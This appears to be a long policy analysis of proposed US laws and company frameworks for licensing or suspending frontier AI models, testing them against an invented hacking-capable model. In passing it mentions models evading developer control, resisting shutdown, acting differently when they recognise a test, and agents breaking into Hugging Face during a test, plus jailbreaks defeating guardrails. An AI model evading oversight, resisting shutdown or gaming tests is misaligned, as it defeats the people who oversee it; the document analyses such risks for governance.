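The definition has no upper limit on risk. A model could bring $30 billion of benefits a year and have a 2% yearly chance of contributing to a cyberattack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss would be $20 billion a year, less than the benefits, so the mitigation would be acceptable under the definition. If five developers each sold such a model and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Each assessor looks at one developer, so none would have to consider the combined risk. The developer would also be the main source for the estimate of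 its model's benefits.

An unfavourable finding has limited consequences. The developer has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must include this opinion in a report to the Under Secretary. The bill mentions "corrective action obligations" but does not explicitly require the developer to carry out a recommendation. The Under Secretary must write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license" and might use them to make some recommendations binding, though that phrase may refer only to the assessors.

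The reports aren't tied to releases either. A developer could release a model the day after one report, with the next not due for six months. An assessor who decides that new capabilities have invalidated the earlier finding must file a supplementary report within seven days, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, but neither step delays the release.

The developer's own safety framework could matter more. A large developer must write, implement and "comply with" it, so breaking it would be illegal. The penalty could reach $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a High-level model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks would become enforceable if it were in the framework. But a developer may change its framework and publish a justification up to 30 days later, so it could weaken the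 promise and release the model the next day.

The Under Secretary could close that loophole through the minimum requirements for frameworks, which must cover how a developer decides whether to deploy a model. A strict official might require every framework to bar the release of a model with a specified capability unless its safeguards met a specified standard. That would be an outcome condition much like those in licensing proposals, though no official would check it before release. Developers would probably argue in court that Congress had authorised only rules about the contents of a document. On the reading test, this part of the bill lets a regulator decide how to treat a clearly capable model but does not require it to do so.

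### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The government's power to stop a model is in Section 8. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition has two layers. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that what the developer does with the model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

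- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to property, not counting falls in share prices

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives assistance that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
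- evades the control of its developer or user

An imminent catastrophic risk is then a "present or impending" one.

Under this definition, the risk has to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so capability alone is not enough. The same weights could present a catastrophic risk when anyone can buy access and none when they run in a sealed laboratory. An order can be limited to certain customers or uses, or to cases where specified safeguards are missing, and the Secretary must lift it to the extent that the danger has gone. A developer can therefore use evidence about safeguards to avoid an order or to end one. Evidence that the model is trustworthy could also help, mainly against the charge that it might commit a crime on its own.

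Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with public weights. To object to such a model, the Secretary would therefore need to show only that it could cause the harm and that someone was likely to use it to do so.

The word "imminent" is harder to interpret. It ordinarily means that the harm is about to happen, and on that reading the Secretary could not stop a model that helps people design pathogens until there was some sign of an attack. But the definition applies "present" to the risk, and a foreseeable and material risk is present as soon as the model is on sale, even if nobody has planned an attack. This broader reading also fits the rest of Section 8 better. A final order lasts 90 days and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly, which would make little sense if the power covered only attacks expected within days. A court might still give weight to the ordinary meaning, especially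 under a heading about emergency orders, and a cautious Secretary might avoid relying on the broader reading.

Developers could use two other parts of the definition to argue that it doesn't apply. One is the requirement that the damage come from a single incident. If a model helped criminals extort $2 million from each of 1,000 small firms, the damage would total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 1,000 separate incidents.

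The bill also has a weakness in how it treats public availability. It excludes information that people can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", which stops a developer from excusing its model by pointing to a rival's. But the separate clause on weapons covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", with no such exception for other models. If a rival already sold a model that wrote working exploits, a developer could claim that such assistance was publicly available. The drafters seem to have meant to avoid this, and could do so by repeating the exception in the weapons clause. Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 proposal has a similar weakness.

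### How a suspension would work

The Secretary has to begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The steps have tight deadlines:

1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time for this, and then serves the order. It takes effect at once.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing.
3. The Secretary has 30 days from receiving the request to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
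4. The provisional order lapses 45 days after service at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must by then have made a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issued a final order.
5. The final order lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If both sides use all their time, the hearing ends on day 40 and the Secretary has five days to issue the final order. A final order is valid only if a provisional order is in force when the Secretary issues it, and the Secretary may not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. So if the Secretary misses the deadline, a model that everyone agrees is dangerous could return to the market and stay there until new evidence appears.

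The government's burden of proof is lighter than it looks. The Secretary bears it at a hearing that the Secretary's own officer may conduct, and the bill does not define "adequate evidence". Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. They can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the order usually stays in force during the lawsuit. The default therefore favours the developer until the Secretary acts, and then the government for the next few weeks. Anyone who violates an order would owe up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring 10 years in prison.

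The order also covers modified versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not distill a suspended model into a smaller one and sell that. It covers internal use too, so the Secretary could have acted on agents like those that broke into Hugging Face during a test, provided the harm was large enough. S. 2938 gives the Energy Department no such power.

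The Secretary needs to know about a danger before any of this can start. Only assessors of very large developers have to refer a danger they find to the Secretary, and they must do so within 72 hours. The Secretary "may" act on the referral but does not have to. A company that had spent $5 billion on AI would have no assessor. Its report on a new model is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so officials might first read about a dangerous capability that same day. If the weights were public, that would be too late, because the order binds the developer and people working with it, but not strangers who had already downloaded the weights.

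### The order against Fable 5

The government had already objected to a model in June 2026, without any of these procedures. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, the order asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials could review them for cybersecurity risks.

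Within days of Anthropic's release of Fable 5, the government discovered that people could get round the model's guardrails. It ordered Anthropic to disable access to its most advanced models for all foreign nationals, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported. Anthropic publicly disagreed, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive, an export control dated 12 June, less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and said it undermined AI safety and governance worldwide.

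The government acted because a safeguard had failed, and the model's ability was a problem only if people could access it. Objections to clearly capable models would usually arise this way. But the export rules included no published standard for how strong Anthropic's guardrails had to be, so the company could not have known in advance what would satisfy the government.

The FRONTIER Act would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction based substantially on that risk. The Secretary could still issue an order limited to foreign users, but would have to explain why a jailbreak made harm on the scale defined in the Act foreseeable, and state what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. An administration that wanted to avoid Section 8 could give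 a different reason, such as a general wish to keep the technology in the United States.

### The Senate talks and the draft that Anthropic wrote

Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating a separate bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, which Reuters learned from Senate aides and others. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

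A power to block releases would in effect be a licence if every developer had to wait for the government's judgement. If releases went ahead unless the government stepped in, as in the House bill, it would be a power to object, and the burden would be on the government. The senators were still discussing how much power to give the government and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

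Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. The proposal therefore never received a bill number, and its terms are known only from people involved in the talks.

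Another draft is easy to confuse with the senators' bill. Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic's representatives had been showing lawmakers a confidential bill on frontier AI. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft has no bill number, and the reports name no congressional sponsor. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes its terms more fully, and many of them are close to those of the House bill.

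| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by an unsupervised model; evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control |
| Assessors | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the Commerce Department |
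| Start of the 72 hours for reporting an imminent risk | When the assessor determines that the risk exists | When the assessor completes the assessment |
| Who suspends a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal judge in Washington, at the department's request |

The House bill and Anthropic's draft start the 72-hour deadline for a referral at different points, which could change its timing by weeks. If an assessor found a serious danger in the first week of a two-month assessment, the House bill would require a referral within three days. Anthropic's draft would let the assessor wait until the assessment ended, though a responsible one presumably wouldn't.

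The judge's role matters more. Under the House bill, the model is off the market while the two sides argue. Under Anthropic's draft, it stays on sale until the department persuades a judge, unless the judge grants a temporary order first. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule because it received a sudden order in June. A good general argument for the rule is that a Secretary serving a volatile administration might otherwise use the power against a company the president disliked. The drawback is that a judge without technical staff would have to decide quickly whether a model's filters were good enough. The department would also have to prove its case in a more demanding setting than its own hearings.

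Both texts require the danger to be imminent, which is a higher bar than the one Anthropic had proposed four months earlier.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

The company's spokesperson said the draft bill represents the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, which it published on 10 June together with Amodei's essay on AI policy. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have mitigated those risks, publish the findings, and answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the agency's power as legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments.

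This proposal is closer to a licence than the October draft is, because a developer that has to "show" mitigation carries at least part of the burden of proof, and the agency itself could act. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the government could block a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even if the harm was not imminent, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) lists four dangers that would call for stricter oversight before release: biological weapons, major cyber threats, uncontrolled behaviour by AI, and dangerous automated research. The October draft's reported triggers do not include dangerous automated research.

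Under the June framework, a model's ability to automate dangerous research would be reason enough for the government to act. Under the reported draft, the model would also have to threaten harm in one of the three other ways. Press accounts of a confidential bill are limited evidence, and a company that wants a law may have softened its proposal to win votes. Anthropic said in June that it was more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

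Neither text would block a model just for being capable. The June framework allows evidence of mitigation and lets the agency decide what risk is "significant". The October draft would let a clearly capable model stay on sale until the government proved an imminent danger.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the missing measurements

OpenAI published its own plan, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", eight days before Anthropic did. It would require an evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before their public release, once CAISI had the staff and skill to do it. The evaluation would cover the model's abilities, how well its safeguards work, and the risk that remains, which are the right subjects for a clearly capable model.

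However, CAISI could only recommend mitigations. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Of the proposals compared here, this one gives the developer of a capable model the most freedom.

In a commentary on each provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objected that the plan depends on measurements that do not exist. Khan says there is no agreed measure for recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), loss of control, hacking, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. CAISI would develop the methods later with the companies it was supposed to measure. The plan also does not define "severe risk", the term it uses to decide what companies must evaluate and when they are liable.

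The objection is strongest for self-improvement and loss of control. For hacking, officials can make some progress without an agreed measure, because a working exploit proves that a model can hack, as it did with Astra. But they lack an accepted way to measure how well safeguards hold against people who keep trying to bypass them, and that becomes the main question once a model is clearly capable.

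Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, a developer that cannot measure its model's risk cannot release it, whereas under an objection law the lack of measurements puts the government at a disadvantage. The House bill partly addresses this by letting the Secretary act without published methods, though any published methods relevant to a finding must be applied before it is made. Its assessors would propose their own benchmarks when they applied for a licence. Two assessors could therefore use different methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer, which chooses its assessor, would have a reason to prefer the more lenient one. The main protection against this is the Under Secretary's power to grant and revoke assessors' licences.

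OpenAI's plan would replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal one. Khan's other main criticism is that if Congress overrode the states before CAISI's methods were ready, there would be a period with neither. Khan suggests replacing the automatic release after a missed deadline with a limited extension, and asks whether government staff could do the assessments themselves, as there are only about five frontier developers. An extension would bring the plan closer to a licence, because the agency's delay would hold the model back for a while, but an assessor without the power to block a release would still have to allow it eventually.

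### Bans and checks before release

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, says it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. The definition of superintelligence includes these abilities, among other criteria:

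- speeding up AI research and development
- getting into secured digital or physical systems without authorisation
- continuing to operate when a person tries to shut it down

Because the ban defines the systems it covers by their abilities, a developer could escape it by showing that its model lacked them. The number of models covered would depend on whether a system must have all the listed abilities or only one. Several models on sale in 2026 could break into secured systems, so if that ability alone were enough, the ban would cover ordinary commercial products, whatever their safeguards. If a system needed every ability on the list, the ban would not cover a hacking model that shut down on request. S. 2938 has a similar gap for models that fall short of its definition of superintelligence.

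The pause is tied to the creation of an agency, so it could end before anyone had worked out how to make such systems safe. The agency would then have to decide what to do with a clearly capable model, and its options would depend on the powers Congress gave it.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the ban, was planning a Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails were in place. Employees of AI companies could face criminal penalties for deploying "unauthorized systems" or disabling technical safeguards. The word "unauthorized" implies that some authority would approve systems before deployment, which would put the burden back on the developer. But the bill would start by prohibiting models based on a capability, self-improvement, so Khan's point about measurement fully applies. Leading AI companies already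 use AI for part of the work of building new models, so a court would need to know how much help counts as self-improvement.

The AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, is milder than the House bill. It would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. A capable model would therefore stay on the market until it had caused such an incident. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed testing and verification led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, and a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The ban would make selling jailbreaking tools riskier, but either the developer would still have to show that its filters worked, or the government would have to show that they didn't.

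### State licences and the rewritten House bill

The House bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. According to the sponsors' summary, this is aimed at existing state laws on frontier safety in California, New York and Illinois. But the covered areas include outside checks on whether a developer has met any requirement to obtain certification "or other approval as a condition of" training or releasing a model, where the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. A state that licensed frontier models would probably be breaking federal law, although the bill creates no federal licence.

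That may change. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. A state could then presumably require a licence for a clearly capable model and choose what evidence to accept.

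H.R. 9925 had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but like S. 2938 it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. The new Democratic majorities will have to share power with a president who has rejected the idea of guardrails on AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won a seat in the House in November, wants federal safety standards, with independent bodies to verify compliance and fines for violations.

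## One clearly capable model put through every scheme

The proposals are easier to compare when the same model goes through each of them. Suppose a large American company has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model works alone for long periods and matches experts on a broad range of tasks. The other facts, all invented, are these:

- With its safeguards off, the model completes a multi-step attack on a test network in 35 of 50 runs.
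- The company sells access through its own servers, gives the hacking functions only to customers it has checked, and monitors what they do. Outside testers get past these measures in 6 of 300 attempts.
- The model has behaved well in tests, but the company cannot prove what it aims at.
- The company earns enough, and spends enough on AI, to meet every size threshold.

The company has no inability evidence for hacking, so its application rests mainly on safeguards that fail 2% of the time.

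### The results

The table runs from schemes that would keep this model off the market to schemes that would allow its sale. The ControlAI row corrects the reversed sentence in the American brief.

| Proposal | Trigger | Condition | Who must prove what | Result for this model | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Capability above a set scale | Pass tests for dangerous capabilities | Developer: the model cannot do the dangerous thing | Refused, if the tests cover hacking | Inferred |
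| Future of Life Institute tiers, 2025 | Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence | Formal verification | Developer: a mathematical proof | Refused, because nobody can supply the proof | Requirement stated, refusal inferred |
| ControlAI's American brief | Over 10²⁵ FLOP for the licence; any AI system for the bans | Risk plan and robust safety case | Developer: a case covering capabilities of concern | Very probably refused | Inferred |
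| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 | Exceptional capability | Adequate protections | Developer: the system is safe | Held back until protections are adequate | Stated, as a power governments should have |
| Audit proposal from an online forum, 2026 | The ten or twelve largest developers | An auditor accepts the safety case | Developer: it manages the risk adequately | Held back unless the auditor accepts 2% | Rule stated, standard open |
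| Center for AI Policy bill, 2024 | Dangerous or near-frontier capability | A high enough score | Developer: evidence for the score | Held back unless the agency grants a permit | Left to the agency |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Possible severe danger | Compliance with safety standards | Developer: safeguards reduce the risk with enough confidence | Sold behind safeguards, or held back | Both outcomes stated, dividing line open |
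| SB 1047, April 2024 version | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | No unreasonable risk | Developer judges first; the attorney general must prove a violation | Sold, if the developer judges the risk reasonable | Inferred |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier models | None before release, as reported | Government: imminent danger, before a judge | Sold unless a judge suspends it | Reported by the press |
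| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | No approval needed | Government: imminent catastrophic risk | Sold unless the Secretary suspends it | Stated |
| OpenAI's blueprint, 2026 | The most capable models | An evaluation that binds nobody | Nobody | Sold | Stated |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Join the testing programme and hand over materials | Developer: it took part | Sold | Inferred |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose models | Maintain four programmes | Developer: the programmes exist | Licensed | Inferred |

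Some of the inferences are fragile. Altman's tests would produce the opposite result if they measured only the filtered product. Another version of ControlAI's brief, written for any country, asks for risk plans that match the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, where they promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. That gives the training licence some force over a finished model, but the company chooses the thresholds.

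The Future of Life Institute's result depends on the model being an expert in most fields. If it were excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else, it would fall into Tier 2, where the company must show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. If attackers made 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse it, about 20 would get past the safeguards, and 14 of those would succeed if real networks resemble the test network. If one successful attack in 100 causes major harm, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. An authority with a limit of one in 1,000 would refuse this version too.

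Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could cite the same 13% as a foreseeable and material risk. But the Secretary would then have to defend the guesses about attackers, whereas the Tier 2 rule requires the company to defend them.

The Senate negotiations have no row because they never produced a public text. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might get the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". A company that stops 98% of attacks could argue that nobody has done better or that perfection is impossible, and the secretary could reply that 14 successful attacks a year are too many.

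### Changing one fact at a time

**The company uses the model only internally.** Altman's tests applied to deployment into the world, so they would no longer rule the model out. The Future of Life Institute's proof requirement would not apply either, though the company would still have needed approval of a safety plan before training. OpenAI's evaluation and the forum proposal's audit both come before a release, so neither would happen. SB 1047's bar on release covered commercial, public or widespread use, so whether it would apply is unclear.

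The result under ControlAI's rule does not change, because the rule covers systems that anyone has "developed or deployed". Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, the company would still need permits for training and for holding the weights. The power to suspend under the FRONTIER Act would also remain. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers must report catastrophic risks that arise from internal use. But the company would no longer have to publish a report on the model, because that duty begins with deployment.

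**The company trains an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixtieth of the original computation.** S. 2938 would still let the company sell the model, but the government would lose its right to test it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power and its bar on other federal restrictions both cover only frontier models. The Secretary could therefore no longer use the emergency power, but an administration could still try export controls against this model. The schemes that depend on capability give the same result as before. So does ControlAI's, because its bans apply below the threshold.

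This case is realistic. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

Training computation is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, or runs that fail and restart. Suppose a company uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to generate its training text. The total is 10% below the federal threshold if data generation is excluded and 20% above it if data generation is included. The definition in the US House of Representatives bill includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention data generation.

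**Testers never get past the safeguards.** The company's case becomes much stronger under Anderljung and colleagues' standards, SB 1047, the forum proposal and the Center for AI Policy's scoring. The government would also have little evidence for an order under the FRONTIER Act. But the safeguards make no difference under S. 2938 or the 2023 framework, which would have let the model through anyway, or under the Future of Life Institute's Tier 3, which requires a proof. The model would also still fail Altman's tests if they measured what it can do without safeguards. Under these schemes, the company has no regulatory reason to improve its safeguards.

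After 300 attempts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. On the earlier assumptions about attackers, a 1% rate would still mean about a 7% chance of major harm each year. Getting that chance below one in 1,000 would require a failure rate under about one in 7,000, and showing that would take some 21,000 attempts without a failure. After only 300 such attempts, the true rate might be 1% or close to zero. A regulator who requires proof that the risk is low enough should therefore refuse the model, and a government that has to prove the risk is too high would lose its case.

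### What silence means in law

When a law has no rule for clearly capable models, a court still has to decide whether a particular company may sell its model. It would start from the general principles that people may do what no law forbids and that an agency has only the powers the legislature gives it. Under a licensing law, the answer then depends on what the applicant must show to get approval.

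If a scheme requires the applicant to prove that its model is safe and has no rule for capable models, the implied default is refusal. The company in the example would have to persuade the agency that a 2% failure rate is safe. If it could not, no clause would entitle it to a licence.

Process conditions lead to the opposite result. Under the framework from Sen. Blumenthal's office, the company would show that it maintains the four programmes. If an oversight body refused a licence because the model can hack, it would be adding a condition that Congress had not written, and the company would have a good chance of winning in court. The law's silence on capability therefore implies approval. Such silence also favours the company under a law that lets the government object, because the model is on sale until an official has grounds to act.

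Two recent Supreme Court decisions make statutory silence riskier for American regulators. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic importance, and keeping a leading AI model off the market would probably qualify. An agency that tried to find a safety standard in the words "risk management" would face both objections.

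Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to decide what level of risk is acceptable, within limits. A regulator therefore has a much stronger position under a bill that delegates this decision than under one that doesn't address it.

### Drugs and nuclear reactors

American drug law has used both default rules. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. From 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. The drug caused severe birth defects in other countries. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to wait for approval and to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Today, a drug stays off the market if the FDA is late.

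The statute requires a company to show that a drug works with "substantial evidence", which it defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA decides what trials are adequate for a given disease and how much harm the benefits can justify. It can approve a drug that is able to cause harm, and it approves some very toxic cancer drugs for patients who are likely to benefit.

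Nuclear law goes further in leaving the details to the regulator. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a finding that a reactor will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, but does not define the phrase. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote the detailed rules, one of which requires calculations showing that if a reactor loses its coolant, the metal casing around the fuel will not get hotter than 2,200°F. A large power reactor always contains enough radioactive material for a disaster, so no applicant can offer inability evidence, and every licence depends on safeguards.

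Both laws therefore establish that a dangerous product can get a licence, and that an applicant that cannot make its case does not get one. Most of the AI proposals leave both points unclear. An AI law could copy these rules without specifying any tests.

The comparison fails mainly because evidence about AI is less predictive. A clinical trial can predict how a drug will affect the next patient, and engineers can calculate how hot a piece of metal will get. But attackers look for whatever the testers missed, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A regulator with the power to demand "adequate" evidence about AI would have no established method to ask for.

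Ball and Ramakrishnan identify another difference. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a drug that has left the factory usually cannot become riskier because of something the company does later. A model on a company's servers can become riskier the day the company weakens a filter. One approval before release would not be enough, and regulators would need something closer to the continuous inspection of nuclear plants. The harm also falls on different people. A patient can weigh a drug's risks with a doctor, but a company whose network fails in an attack by a model has usually had no say in that model's sale.

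The early years of nuclear power are a better match for AI because regulators then had little experience. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the government to issue a construction permit for the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan and postpone the full safety finding until the owners wanted to operate it. In 1966 the reactor had a partial meltdown that did not harm the public. ControlAI's training licence would likewise come before the most important evidence, and a company that had spent billions on training would press hard for approval afterwards.

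### Should the law specify the answer?

The best reason to leave the answer open is that the methods keep changing. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith wrote that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy" and that speed might be a regulator's most important attribute. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball thought that a standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September. He argued that companies learn which guardrails work only when large numbers of people use them.

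The history of hacking tests supports this. If Congress had barred in 2024 any model that could raise a novice to the level of an apprentice hacker, by 2026 the law would have barred the leading models of both OpenAI and Anthropic, including versions that only defenders could use. Congress would have had to amend it quickly.

The opposing argument is that an undefined standard becomes either a formality or a refusal. In June 2026, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Ball wrote in his newsletter that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission, so the answer would always be "no". He was about to join OpenAI and so had an interest in the outcome. The order against Anthropic ended within three weeks, sooner than he expected.

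Officials also have a personal reason to refuse. They would be blamed if a model they had approved attacked a hospital, but few people would notice the attacks that a delayed model might have prevented. Delay could cost the company a lot. According to Hyperdimensional, developers earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release. If that period is six months, the 60 days that the Center for AI Policy's bill allows for a decision would take up a third of it.

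Approval becomes a formality more slowly. Suppose an agency without a fixed limit approves the example model, whose safeguards fail 2% of the time. The next applicant's model has safeguards that fail a quarter more often, and the applicant argues that the difference is too small to justify a refusal. If each later applicant does the same, the agency will license a fifth model with a failure rate of about 4.9% without ever having decided that this rate was acceptable.

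Smith warned that underspecified requirements could leave critical gaps, but his own suggestion for deployment licences is underspecified. He would require a company to show that a model "would behave in a safe manner", without specifying how safe the model must be or how the company could show it.

The argument from changing methods is a good reason to leave test procedures and numbers to an agency. It is a much weaker reason to leave out whether a capable model can get a licence at all, or who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Better tests will not settle either question, and Congress answered both for drugs. An AI statute could follow the same pattern in three clauses:

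1. The agency may not refuse a model only because it has a dangerous capability.
2. The agency must refuse if the developer has not shown, through independent attempts to defeat the safeguards, that the yearly risk of major harm is below a published limit.
3. The agency must set the limit, publish its assumptions about attackers, and review both every year.

With a limit of one in 1,000 and the assumptions above, the example model would fail. The company would know that it had to reduce its failure rate from 2% to less than one in 7,000, or reduce the number of people who could try. The assumptions about attackers are the weak point because they could be wrong by a large factor. Publishing them would at least let the company and outside experts dispute them before the decision.

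### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate mainly the company rather than the model. Their rules might apply, for example, to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous when the bank's own processes fail.

The approach would still cover the company in the example if it kept the model to itself or trained it with a sixtieth of the computation. A regulator could also examine risks that do not come from a single model. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a powerful agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a weaker model that has dangerous biological knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but the two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if the law applied only to models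 with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

However, covering the company does not settle whether it may sell the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the requirements open, and they could range from publishing information to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. If the law required only publication, the company could sell the example model. If it required approval for major decisions, the regulator would again have to judge the 2% failure rate. Ball's newsletter proposes private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, who would at first check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Ball accepts that relying on the companies' own frameworks is a legitimate criticism, but he thinks the companies are currently best placed to write them and that the auditors might later develop common standards. Until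 then, the example model would pass if its developer's framework tolerated a 2% failure rate.

Companies might try to avoid the trigger by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related firms as one. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious.

A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop. If a smaller firm could build an equally good hacking model two years later for $200 million, a $1 billion trigger would not cover that firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, and recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. They also consider a trigger for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, but advise caution because experts still disagree about how to identify such capabilities.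 That trigger would cover the smaller firm, but it would also give the firm a reason not to test its model's hacking ability.
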